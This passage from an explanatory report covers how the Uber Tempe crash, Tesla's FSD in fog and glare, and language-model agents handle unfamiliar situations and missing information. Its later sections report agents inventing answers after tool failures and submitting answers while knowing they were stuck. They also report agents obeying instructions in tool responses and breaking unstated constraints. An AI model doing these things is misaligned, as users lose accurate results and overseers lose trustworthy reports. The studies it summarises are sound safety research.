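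### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's own records to reconstruct its approach.

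Visibility was not the main problem. Street lights lit the dry road, and the car had lidar, radar and cameras, none of which reported a fault. The case shows what can go wrong even when the sensors work.

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
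| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. It then delayed braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

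Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and its class, which suggested a likely goal. Whenever the software reclassified the woman crossing the road, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It gave unknown objects no goal and assumed they would stay where they were. It also gave no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because its design did not account for jaywalking. The software could still have used her speed to predict that she would cross the road if it had steadily classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

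### Which ability failed at each step

The first failure was in inferring where she was heading. From 5.2 seconds before the car arrived, the lidar had a series of positions, and a few positions are enough to estimate an object's direction and speed without knowing what it is. Suppose she moved 1.4 metres sideways between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds. At the same pace, she would be another 5.9 metres across the road when the car arrived.

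Uncertainty about the class is no reason to forget the track. A system that kept a belief about both would predict

p(path | track) = Σ_c P(c | track) · p(path | c, track)

where c is the class and the track is the series of earlier positions. When the evidence shifts from "vehicle" to "bicycle", the weights P(c | track) change but the track remains. Uber's software in effect gave one class all the weight and deleted the track each time it chose another. The sum also needs a crossing path among its possibilities. If the model gives no chance of anyone crossing there, better tracking helps much less.

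The system also failed to recognise its own incompetence. Its label for the same object changed at least six times in 4.4 seconds, which was good evidence that the classifier was unreliable on this input. The software had no rule for responding cautiously to this instability, such as by slowing down.

The car had time to slow down, even though Uber had limited its braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s² per second. Under these limits, stopping from 44 mph takes about 41 metres, so the car could have stopped before reaching the pedestrian if it had started braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact. At that moment, the system classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

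By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian required harder braking than the software's limits allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before braking because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second the software could check the hazard, or the operator could take over, but nothing alerted the operator that the delay had begun. The software also would not brake at full strength to reduce the severity of a crash it could not avoid. The NTSB accepts that a short delay may be reasonable on technical grounds, but concludes that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable made road testing more dangerous.

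The fallback was a human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB names her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. An attentive driver leaving the bend 3.9 seconds before impact could have waited up to 1.9 seconds before braking fully and still stopped in time.

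The Volvo's own emergency braking could have served as a separate safeguard, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Slight braking was often enough because it gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat.

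Uber then changed the software to keep an object's track after reclassification, allow for jaywalking, and brake without the delay. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the crash data through the new software and reported that the software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on the crash that prompted several of the changes, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unfamiliar situation. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

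The Tempe crash, which Plaut counts among the harms of distributional shift, only partly fits that description. The software was not designed for a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crossing, but the people who ran the tests were familiar with the situation. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met such pedestrians and had been trained for this.

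### Stopping within the distance one can see

Poor visibility adds a problem that better tracking cannot solve, because an obstacle may come into view too late. Suppose a car travels at 27 m/s (about 60 mph), its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and it brakes at 6 m/s². If v is the speed, the stopping distance is

1.5v + v² / (2 × 6) = 40.5 + 60.75 ≈ 101 metres.

If fog limits visibility to 60 metres, a driver travelling at 27 m/s (60 mph) can first see a stationary car 2.2 seconds before reaching it. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver travels 40.5 metres before braking and, decelerating at 6 m/s², hits the car at about 22 m/s. The highest speed v at which the driver could stop in time satisfies 1.5v + v²/12 = 60, which gives about 19 m/s (43 mph).

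The next table shows what a warning can achieve at 27 m/s if the driver was relying on the car until then.

| Warning before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 27 m/s |
| 2 seconds | 24 m/s |
| 3 seconds | 16 m/s |
| 3.75 seconds or more | No impact |

A warning given less than 1.5 seconds before impact comes too late for the driver to brake. Even a perfect obstacle detector cannot give 3.75 seconds of warning in this fog, because the obstacle is visible for only 2.2 seconds. The car therefore has to respond to the fog itself, before an obstacle is visible.

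To choose a safe speed in fog, a car needs to estimate how far it can see, perhaps from the most distant lane markings its cameras can still make out. It doesn't need to know what is in the fog. If the estimate ranges from 40 to 80 metres, the safe speed is between about 15 and 23 m/s, and the car should choose the lower figure. It also has to start slowing early, because slowing gently from 27 to 19 m/s, at 2 m/s², takes about 90 metres. Braking harder shortens that distance but makes it more likely that a driver behind, in the same fog, will run into the car.

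Automatic braking can react faster than a driver. If it responds in half a second, the safe speed with 60 metres of visibility rises to 24 m/s. This holds only if the system reliably detects an obstacle as soon as it comes within 60 metres.

### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so a person has to supervise it and be ready to take over. It perceives the road through cameras alone. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced what it calls a degradation detection system. This system is meant to recognise incompetence, in the sense used here, by detecting when the cameras can't see well, and to warn the driver.

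The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining this detector in October 2024. CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* describes the four crashes that prompted the inquiry. In one, a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian. The other three involved Model 3 cars, and one report alleged an injury.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) explains why and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

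Losing track of a vehicle is a different failure from never detecting it. If glare hides a car that was 50 metres ahead a second ago, the car is almost certainly still there, and a tracking filter like the one in the parked-van example would keep it in the system's belief state. If the cameras never detected the car, the filter has nothing to track, and the only safeguard is for the system to recognise that its view is poor and drive cautiously. NHTSA has not published how many crashes were of each kind.

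NHTSA (2026) opened the new stage to assess whether FSD can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver in time to respond. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the first stage. That figure includes vehicles with the system whether or not they have failed.

Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the upgrade to an engineering analysis means NHTSA has enough information to suggest that the problem may be real and significant. The upgrade is not a finding of defect. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* calls it the step that typically precedes a recall, and reports that NHTSA "found" that the detector fails to warn drivers. NHTSA concluded more cautiously that the available data "raise concerns" that it fails to do so.

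Nine crashes also can't show how often the detector fails, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many times FSD has driven through glare or fog without trouble. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

### Tesla's response and the questions that remain

Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This does not mean it would have prevented those three, and it would apparently not have changed the other six.

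Tesla has also publicly claimed a breakthrough it calls direct photon counting, which it says eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla did not immediately respond to a Bloomberg News request for comment on the upgraded investigation.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In several of them, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the system disengaging. It also asks which conditions the system can't recognise at all.

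These delays add up. If the system needs one second to recognise the fog and half a second to issue an alert, and the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, a car at 27 m/s travels 81 metres before the driver brakes. It needs 142 metres to stop. Each further second of delay adds 27 metres to the stopping distance.

The form of the alert can also affect how quickly a driver reacts. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked why. A driver who is looking away may not notice a silent yellow message. If the change lengthened the average reaction from 1.5 to 3 seconds, it would add about 40 metres to the stopping distance, but no published measurement shows that reactions slowed.

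A gentler alert may have been justified, because drivers learn to ignore a system that chimes at every patch of glare. NHTSA has also asked for the numbers of correct and false alarms for two versions of the detector, the thresholds they use, and an account of whether the system missed more real hazards after Tesla reduced unnecessary braking.

On the day it sent these questions, NHTSA closed an older investigation into the opposite error, in which cars slowed down unexpectedly. The agency cited a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The closure suggests that Tesla has some room to make its cars more cautious. It doesn't show how much, because the investigation concerned the braking that drivers had experienced, and a more sensitive detector would cause more of it.

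Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but on 6 August NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for completing the answer on false alarms to 23 September, because the supporting studies would take longer to compile. Outsiders may learn little from the replies. Land Line found 55 documents in the file for the first stage, and nearly all were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026), from October, describes the investigation as continuing, and its timeline lists no recall or closure since the upgrade in March.

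### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in 2021 against combining radar with cameras. When their readings conflict, the car has to choose between them, and since cameras give much more precise information, Musk preferred to improve the cameras. The argument has some force. Automotive radar has difficulty distinguishing a stopped car from a bridge or a sign above the road, and a car that brakes for bridges endangers the traffic behind it. Using a single type of sensor is also cheaper and leaves fewer combinations to test.

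More sensors also do not guarantee that a vehicle will interpret its surroundings better. The Uber car had all three types, but its software still failed to identify what they had detected. The sensor-removal benchmarks showed that some detectors that combine cameras and lidar perform very badly without lidar.

The argument for adding radar or lidar is that they fail under different conditions from cameras. Glare blinds a camera but not a radar, and radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, though thick fog and heavy snow scatter its pulses. In Tempe, the radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and the lidar 5.2 seconds before, but she was visible in the forward camera's recording for only about the last 2 seconds. This comparison makes cameras look slightly worse than they are, since investigators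 found that people could see much better at the site than a second recording from the car suggested.

The answer to Musk's question about which sensor to believe depends on the conditions. In the earlier example, an obstacle is present 10% of the time, a camera misses 10% of obstacles and a radar misses 20%. Suppose that in fog the camera misses 80%, and both sensors' false alarm rates stay the same. The table gives the probability that an obstacle is present when the camera reports nothing, with and without a radar that reports one.

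| | Camera only | Camera, plus a radar that reports an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| System assumes clear air | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| System recognises the fog | 8.6% | 43% |

Under the costs used earlier, a car should slow down to look when the probability of an obstacle is above 2.2%. The only car that drives on is the one that has no radar and does not recognise the fog (upper left cell). The car that has radar and recognises the fog has by far the best estimate. The disagreement between camera and radar is therefore hard to interpret only if the system gives the camera the same weight in all weather.

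The dispute is therefore partly about the degradation detector. If it works reliably and early, cameras alone can be safe in fog, though the car will have to drive slowly or hand over to the driver. If it doesn't, a camera-only car has no second source of evidence to expose its mistake. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* overstates the problem by describing such a car as "essentially blind" in fog or glare. NHTSA says performance "degrades significantly", and a car that has lost only part of its vision but doesn't detect the loss may be more dangerous than one that detects it is blind and stops.

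During the first stage, Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on vision alone. The document's contents are not public. NHTSA has asked for the related messages, tests and safety assessments, which may clarify Tesla's internal views. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item based on Electrek's reporting, repeats second-hand claims that Tesla engineers had warned that rain and sun could blind the cameras, and that Musk conceded in a private message that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but held that no good enough radar existed.

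None of this shows that radar would have prevented the nine crashes. A fair test would compare crash rates per mile in fog and glare for similar cars with and without radar. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but did not ask for miles in poor visibility separately. Mileage in clear weather cannot replace those figures, for the same reason that the 3/n rule gives no bound for conditions missing from the trials.

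### Detecting unfamiliar scenes and recovering from them

Researchers have tried to build both abilities into the planner, the part of the system that chooses the car's path. An influential early attempt is *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* by Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020). Their method, robust imitative planning, trains several networks on recordings of expert driving. Each network estimates how likely an expert would be to take a proposed path.

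The car uses these likelihoods twice. If the networks disagree strongly about a path, measured by the variance of their log-likelihoods, the scene is probably unfamiliar. To choose a path, a cautious version of the planner scores each option by the network that likes it least:

best path = argmax over y of [ min over k of log q_k(y | x) ]

Here y is a path, x is what the car observes, and q_k is the likelihood from network k. Suppose the car reaches its first roundabout and three networks rate two options.

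| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on at speed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| Slow down and follow the curve | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.2 |

Averaging across the networks favours carrying on, although one network rates this as very unlike expert driving. The cautious rule picks the slower path, which no network rates so poorly. When the networks disagree too much for any choice to be safe, an adaptive version requests help from an expert driver and learns from the answer.

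Filos and colleagues also built a simulated benchmark, CARNOVEL, with features such as roundabouts, hills and unusual turns that were absent from training. Their methods beat the alternatives they tested, and they claimed only to detect and recover from some shifts. The benchmark introduced new road and traffic conditions rather than poor visibility, so we cannot infer from the results how the method would perform in fog. Like other ensembles, the method gives no warning when all its networks make the same mistake.

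In 2025, work shifted towards rare situations and larger models. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, released WOD-E2E, a collection of driving segments chosen for events that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. People rated alternative paths for these segments, so a planner can get credit for a sensible path even if the human driver took a different one. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) writes out a chain of reasons before it produces a path, which is meant to help it handle situations that its training data barely cover. This may improve inference, since general knowledge can make up for missing examples. However, the written reasons do not provide a calibrated estimate of whether the path is right, and a model can reason fluently from a view of the scene that lacks the important object.

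Two of the 2026 methods described earlier, *ModalPatch* and Scarbro and Mangal's shield, deal more directly with missing observations. The shield applies the same worst-case logic as Filos and colleagues' method, but to a set of beliefs instead of networks. Neither *ModalPatch* nor the shield has yet been shown to warn a driver in time on a foggy road.

### What ISO 21448 asks of developers

Most safety engineering for cars used to concentrate on faults, such as a broken wire or a crashed processor, which the older standard ISO 26262 covers. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, published in full in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. The Tempe crash is a clear example, since no sensor or system reported a failure.

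Under the standard, developers must describe what the function is supposed to do and where, then look for its weaknesses and the "triggering conditions" that expose them. For a camera system, low sun is a triggering condition, an overexposed image is the weakness, and a failure to brake for a stopped car is the hazard. Developers must then reduce the risk by improving the function or restricting its use, and show by analysis and testing that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also keep watching for problems after release.

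The safety standard ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to change the design to address known hazardous scenarios. They have to search for unknown ones by driving in varied conditions, running simulations and studying accidents, until they can argue that few remain. Uber's operators knew about jaywalkers, so by this classification jaywalking was a known hazard that the design did not address.

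ISO 21448 prescribes a process and leaves the engineering decisions to the developer. It does not require radar, set a maximum time for a visibility warning, or fix a tolerable rate of missed obstacles. A company can follow every step and still set its limits badly. But the company must write down which conditions it considered and why it judged the remaining risk acceptable, so a regulator can challenge its reasoning. NHTSA has requested this sort of record in many of its questions to Tesla.

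The standard also covers misuse that developers can reasonably foresee, most obviously a driver who stops watching the road. NHTSA has asked Tesla to list the kinds of misuse it considered and what it did about each. The agency has also asked whether public statements by the company and Musk, including one that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions, imply more capability than the system has.

Tesla mainly monitors drivers with a camera inside the car that follows the face and eyes. According to Digital Trends' account of the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate in poor light, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Drivers put on sunglasses when the sun is low and bright, so the glare that weakens the car's view of the road can also disable its check that the driver is watching.

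## Language-model agents with missing information

An agent built on a language model works mostly from text, such as a person's description of the task and the outputs of the tools it calls, which might be a database query or a software test. The description may leave out a requirement, and a tool may return an error or a wrong value. The agent can then infer the missing information, look for it, ask a person or stop.

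Unfamiliar text is harder to detect than unfamiliar camera images, because outsiders rarely have the training data to compare it with. Even developers must choose which of their data to compare it with. Plaut notes that a situation may be absent from the later training that turns a model into an assistant, but present in the far larger body of text the model learned from first. Researchers therefore look mainly for signs of uncertainty in the model's output.

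### What answer probabilities reveal

A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Plaut and co-authors tested whether these probabilities indicate the model's confidence in an answer. They gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and told them to reply with a single letter. The probability of the chosen letter corresponds to the largest class probability in an image classifier.

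Base models, which are trained only to predict text, are well calibrated, and earlier research found that more capable ones are better calibrated. Plaut found that chat models, which developers train further to hold conversations, were poorly calibrated at every level of capability. But in both kinds of model, answers to which the model assigned a higher probability were more likely to be right, and this relation was stronger in more capable models. Plaut concludes that the further training distorts the model's information about its uncertainty without erasing it.

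A developer who needs 90% accuracy can't simply accept every answer that a chat model gives a probability of at least 90%. By testing the model on labelled examples, the developer might find that answers given a probability above 98% are right nine times out of ten, and set the threshold there. That threshold could still give lower accuracy when the questions change.

An agent's task may also involve dozens of steps, and no single token represents success. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that a weaker model keep updating its estimated chance of success from the uncertainty in its output, and hand the task to a stronger model when the expected benefit is large enough. In simulations, the method failed when the estimate was badly calibrated. The paper leaves open whether the token probabilities of current models are calibrated well enough for the method to work.

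### A mistake that later work builds on

A language-model agent that misreads a requirement may write code based on the mistake, and its later work then depends on that code. This differs from a driving system misreading a single camera frame, since the next frame gives it a new view of the road.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured the effect with 280 chains of 20 programming requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left after the previous request. Hidden tests checked the work, but the agents never saw the results.

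On average, the agents completed 95% of individual requests. If failures were independent, they would complete 20 in a row 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). They actually did so in 39% of chains, without any failure or broken test. The final code passed every test in a higher share of chains, 51%, because agents sometimes repaired earlier damage by accident or in passing.

However, agents were more likely to fail a request if they had failed earlier ones. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 95.8% of requests when no earlier request had failed, but on 61.1% when at least three had. Difficult projects might explain some of that difference, so Cuadron and Gupta also ran the same requests on the human developers' code. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on their own broken code than on the developers' code. When their earlier code had passed the tests, they did nearly as well on it as on the developers'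 code.

The agents were also poor at finding the mistakes. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time. Telling the agents only that verification had failed, then allowing one attempt at repair, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, although the repairs also made some previously passing tests fail.

### HiL-Bench and the three kinds of blocker

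These agents had complete specifications. HiL-Bench, which the data company Scale AI released in April 2026, removes part of the specification and measures whether agents ask for it. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 software tasks and 150 tasks that require an SQL database query. Human experts put three to five "blockers", or gaps that prevent a correct solution, into each task, for a total of 1,131.

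- Missing information (42% of blockers). A request to count "quick pit stops" in motor races does not say how short a quick stop is.
- Ambiguous requests (36%). A request covers "countries in the Middle East", and people disagree about which countries belong.
- Contradictory information (22%). A request for statistics about schools in northern California names schools in the south.

The agent can ask a simulated person questions through a tool called ask_human(). Another language model compares each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing information; otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". According to Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, the agents are told that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should use the tool when they can't resolve something themselves.

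Most blockers become apparent only during the work, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss most of them. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the SQL requests and ask questions but not examine the databases, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

### The Ask-F1 score

Ask-F1 combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. The score is their harmonic mean:

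Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. If it had resolved the same four blockers with five questions, it would have scored 80%.

The formula treats unnecessary questions and missed blockers alike, though their consequences differ. When a task has five blockers, an agent that asks one good question and resolves one blocker scores 33% and fails the task, while an agent that asks 20 questions and resolves all five scores 40% and can finish. Where failure has serious consequences and a question takes a minute to answer, the second agent is much better than its score indicates.

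The table gives the main results. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Tasks and model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| SQL, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| SQL, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
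| SQL, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Part of the fall occurs because an agent must resolve every blocker in a task, so one that resolves most blockers can still fail most tasks. If an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each blocker independently, it resolves all four in a typical SQL task about 14% of the time. It does so in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's 39.3%.

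The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average and usually proceeded on a false belief. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, many of them too broad. Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Without a way to ask questions, it did this in 45% of the SQL failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. With the asking tool, the share was still 40%, but each figure comes from only 20 cases.

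### How the selection of tasks affects the results

Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model came close to 90% with full information. They also rejected blockers where an agent could guess the missing detail, including common defaults such as three retries. These rules meant that an agent that did not ask would nearly always fail. The fall from 90.7% to 39.3% shows how badly Claude Opus 4.6 asked for information when it had to, but doesn't show how often missing information makes it fail in ordinary work, where a sensible guess is often good enough.

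Every task also contains several blockers, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would interrupt someone whose request was already complete. If only one request in a hundred had a gap, a much larger share of the same agent's questions would be needless. Detectors of rare unfamiliar inputs have the same problem.

The simulated person is less helpful than most real people. It rejects broad questions, whereas a colleague would probably ask what the agent meant. It also resolves at most one blocker per question, and it missed 9% of the relevant questions in a check against human judgements.

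### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, to ask better questions. They trained it on 120 tasks from one domain at a time. The model received 0.3 points for each question that targeted a new blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received points equal to the share of blockers it had found, from 0 to 1.

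In a task with four blockers, finding one more adds 0.25 to the final reward. A question with probability p of finding a new blocker therefore has an expected reward of 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) + 0.25p, which is positive when p is above about 15%. This trains the model to ask even when the question will probably be irrelevant. A developer with busier users could raise the 0.1 penalty for irrelevant questions.

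Precision and recall rose on new tasks, as did the share of tasks passed, even though the reward did not depend on solving them. Training on SQL also improved results on software tasks, and vice versa, though by less than training in the same domain did.

Trinh and colleagues infer that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve. The model may instead have learned that every task in the benchmark is missing several pieces of information, which is true in both domains and would produce the same transfer. Giving the trained model complete specifications and counting its questions would help distinguish these explanations. Each domain's test set had only 30 tasks, so one task changes the pass rate by more than three percentage points.

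### Results for newer models

In the paper's appendix on more recent models, GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the software tasks with 55% recall, compared with 1% and 27% for GPT-5.4. It passed 29% of tasks across both domains. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 27.7% on Scale AI's leaderboard, with a margin of error of 5.3 points, so it may be no better than Claude Opus 4.6, which passed 24.3%. Neither the paper nor the leaderboard covers GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or later models, and the jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 makes it risky to assume that they would score similarly to the models tested.

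In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and four other recent models on a related problem. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and each of the other six left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or absent. They ran every model with four different harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), making 20,160 runs in total.

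Gaps in the goal lowered the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points, partly because many agents stopped to ask questions and got no reply. Gaps in the context made agents use more text, presumably to search for what was missing. Gaps in the constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the intended constraints fell by 73.0 points.

An agent that has never been told of a rule may break it without any fault in its reasoning, so some violations are unavoidable. Missing prohibitions are still the most worrying gaps for safety. An agent without a goal has to stop, but nothing prompts it to ask about a prohibition it doesn't know exists. Huang and colleagues estimated the value of the agents' questions by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked one with the same system's average result on the task with no information missing.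 By this estimate, answers would have let the agents complete much of the unfinished work but would have prevented few of the violations.

### Errors and false values from tools

When a tool returns an error message, the agent can see that information is missing and should usually retry. A false value in the right format is harder to notice, like a reading of "no wind" from a jammed wind gauge. The agent can only detect it by checking the value against another source.

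*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* tests whether a language model's probabilities separate the two. The researchers took conversations between a shop's customer-service agent and its customers and changed the result of one order lookup. They replaced it with an error message, changed the order's status, or inserted somebody else's payment method.

They then measured how surprising the returned text was to Qwen3-8B, a small model:

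surprise = −(1/n) × log P(text | what the model has read)

where n is the number of tokens. They calculated this once when the model had read only the tool's specification, and once when it had also read the conversation. For all 53 unaltered results, reading the conversation made the text less surprising. A result that contradicts the conversation should benefit less from it. The table counts the cases in which each change had an effect. The last column includes only cases in which the model was not already almost certain of its next action.

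| Altered result | More surprising from the specification alone | Benefited less from the conversation | Changed the likeliest next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 | 15 of 22 |
| Wrong order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 6 of 20 |
| Wrong payment method | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 | 0 of 16 |

The wrong payment method stood out in 30 of the 31 cases where the right one had appeared earlier in the conversation, and in none of the six where it had not. The wrong order status hardly stood out, because recognising the contradiction required understanding the customer's account or the shop's rules. An alarm based on surprise would therefore have missed the wrong status, even though it was the only one of the two errors that sometimes changed what the agent would do next.

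Error messages also left a longer-lasting trace than false values. After an error message, the next tool result was more surprising than normal in all 51 cases that continued. After a false value there was no consistent effect, so a monitor that looks for odd text later in the conversation would probably find nothing. A larger model might notice contradictions in meaning that this one missed, and the study altered only one type of lookup.

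### OpenAgent and tasks with no solution

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of changes in a setting they call OpenAgent, where the user's wording, the available tools, the tools' responses or the whole subject could differ from training. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to look up places and do calculations. One version learned by imitating correct examples and another by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers.

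The imitating version relied heavily on the names of tools. It would call a familiar tool even after the researchers had rewritten the tool's description to forbid using it. The rewarded version relied more on the descriptions and followed instructions in responses to switch tools. When the researchers reversed the order in which two tools had to run, both versions did badly and kept to the old order, although the documentation stated the new one.

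Both versions also rarely refused when a task had become impossible. If a necessary tool failed and there was no substitute, the imitating version typically answered as if the tool had worked. The rewarded version often remarked that the tool was unavailable but then invented an answer, because its training had only ever rewarded answers.

Lv and colleagues then made 30% of the imitation examples abnormal. Some contained a fault the agent could recover from, some contained a fatal error after which it should refuse, and others had reworded tool descriptions. The table shows the effect on two tests. The first measures the change in accuracy from normal conditions when a response contains an instruction to use a different tool. The second measures the share of impossible tasks that the agent refused.

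| Training examples | Told to switch tools (points) | Refused impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal only | −45.3 | 0.2% |
| With recoverable faults | −3.2 | 1.7% |
| With fatal errors | −36.5 | 99.2% |
| With reworded tools | −34.2 | 2.1% |
| With all three | −5.3 | 99.6% |

Learning to work around a fault taught the model almost nothing about when to give up, and learning to give up did little to help it work around a fault. This is direct evidence that an agent can have one ability without the other, at least in a small model doing simple tasks. The near-perfect refusal rate should be treated with some caution, because the fatal errors in the test closely resembled those in the new examples. In real work, an agent often can't tell whether another tool or another hour of searching would solve the problem.

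### Letting agents quit

Developers can also change an agent's behaviour without training it. Plaut reports an experiment in which colleagues told agents they could quit. The experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools, so that mistakes do no real damage. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for both safety and helpfulness.

The researchers ran 12 models on every task with each of three prompts. The first did not mention quitting, and the second said that the agent could quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely.

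| Prompt | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
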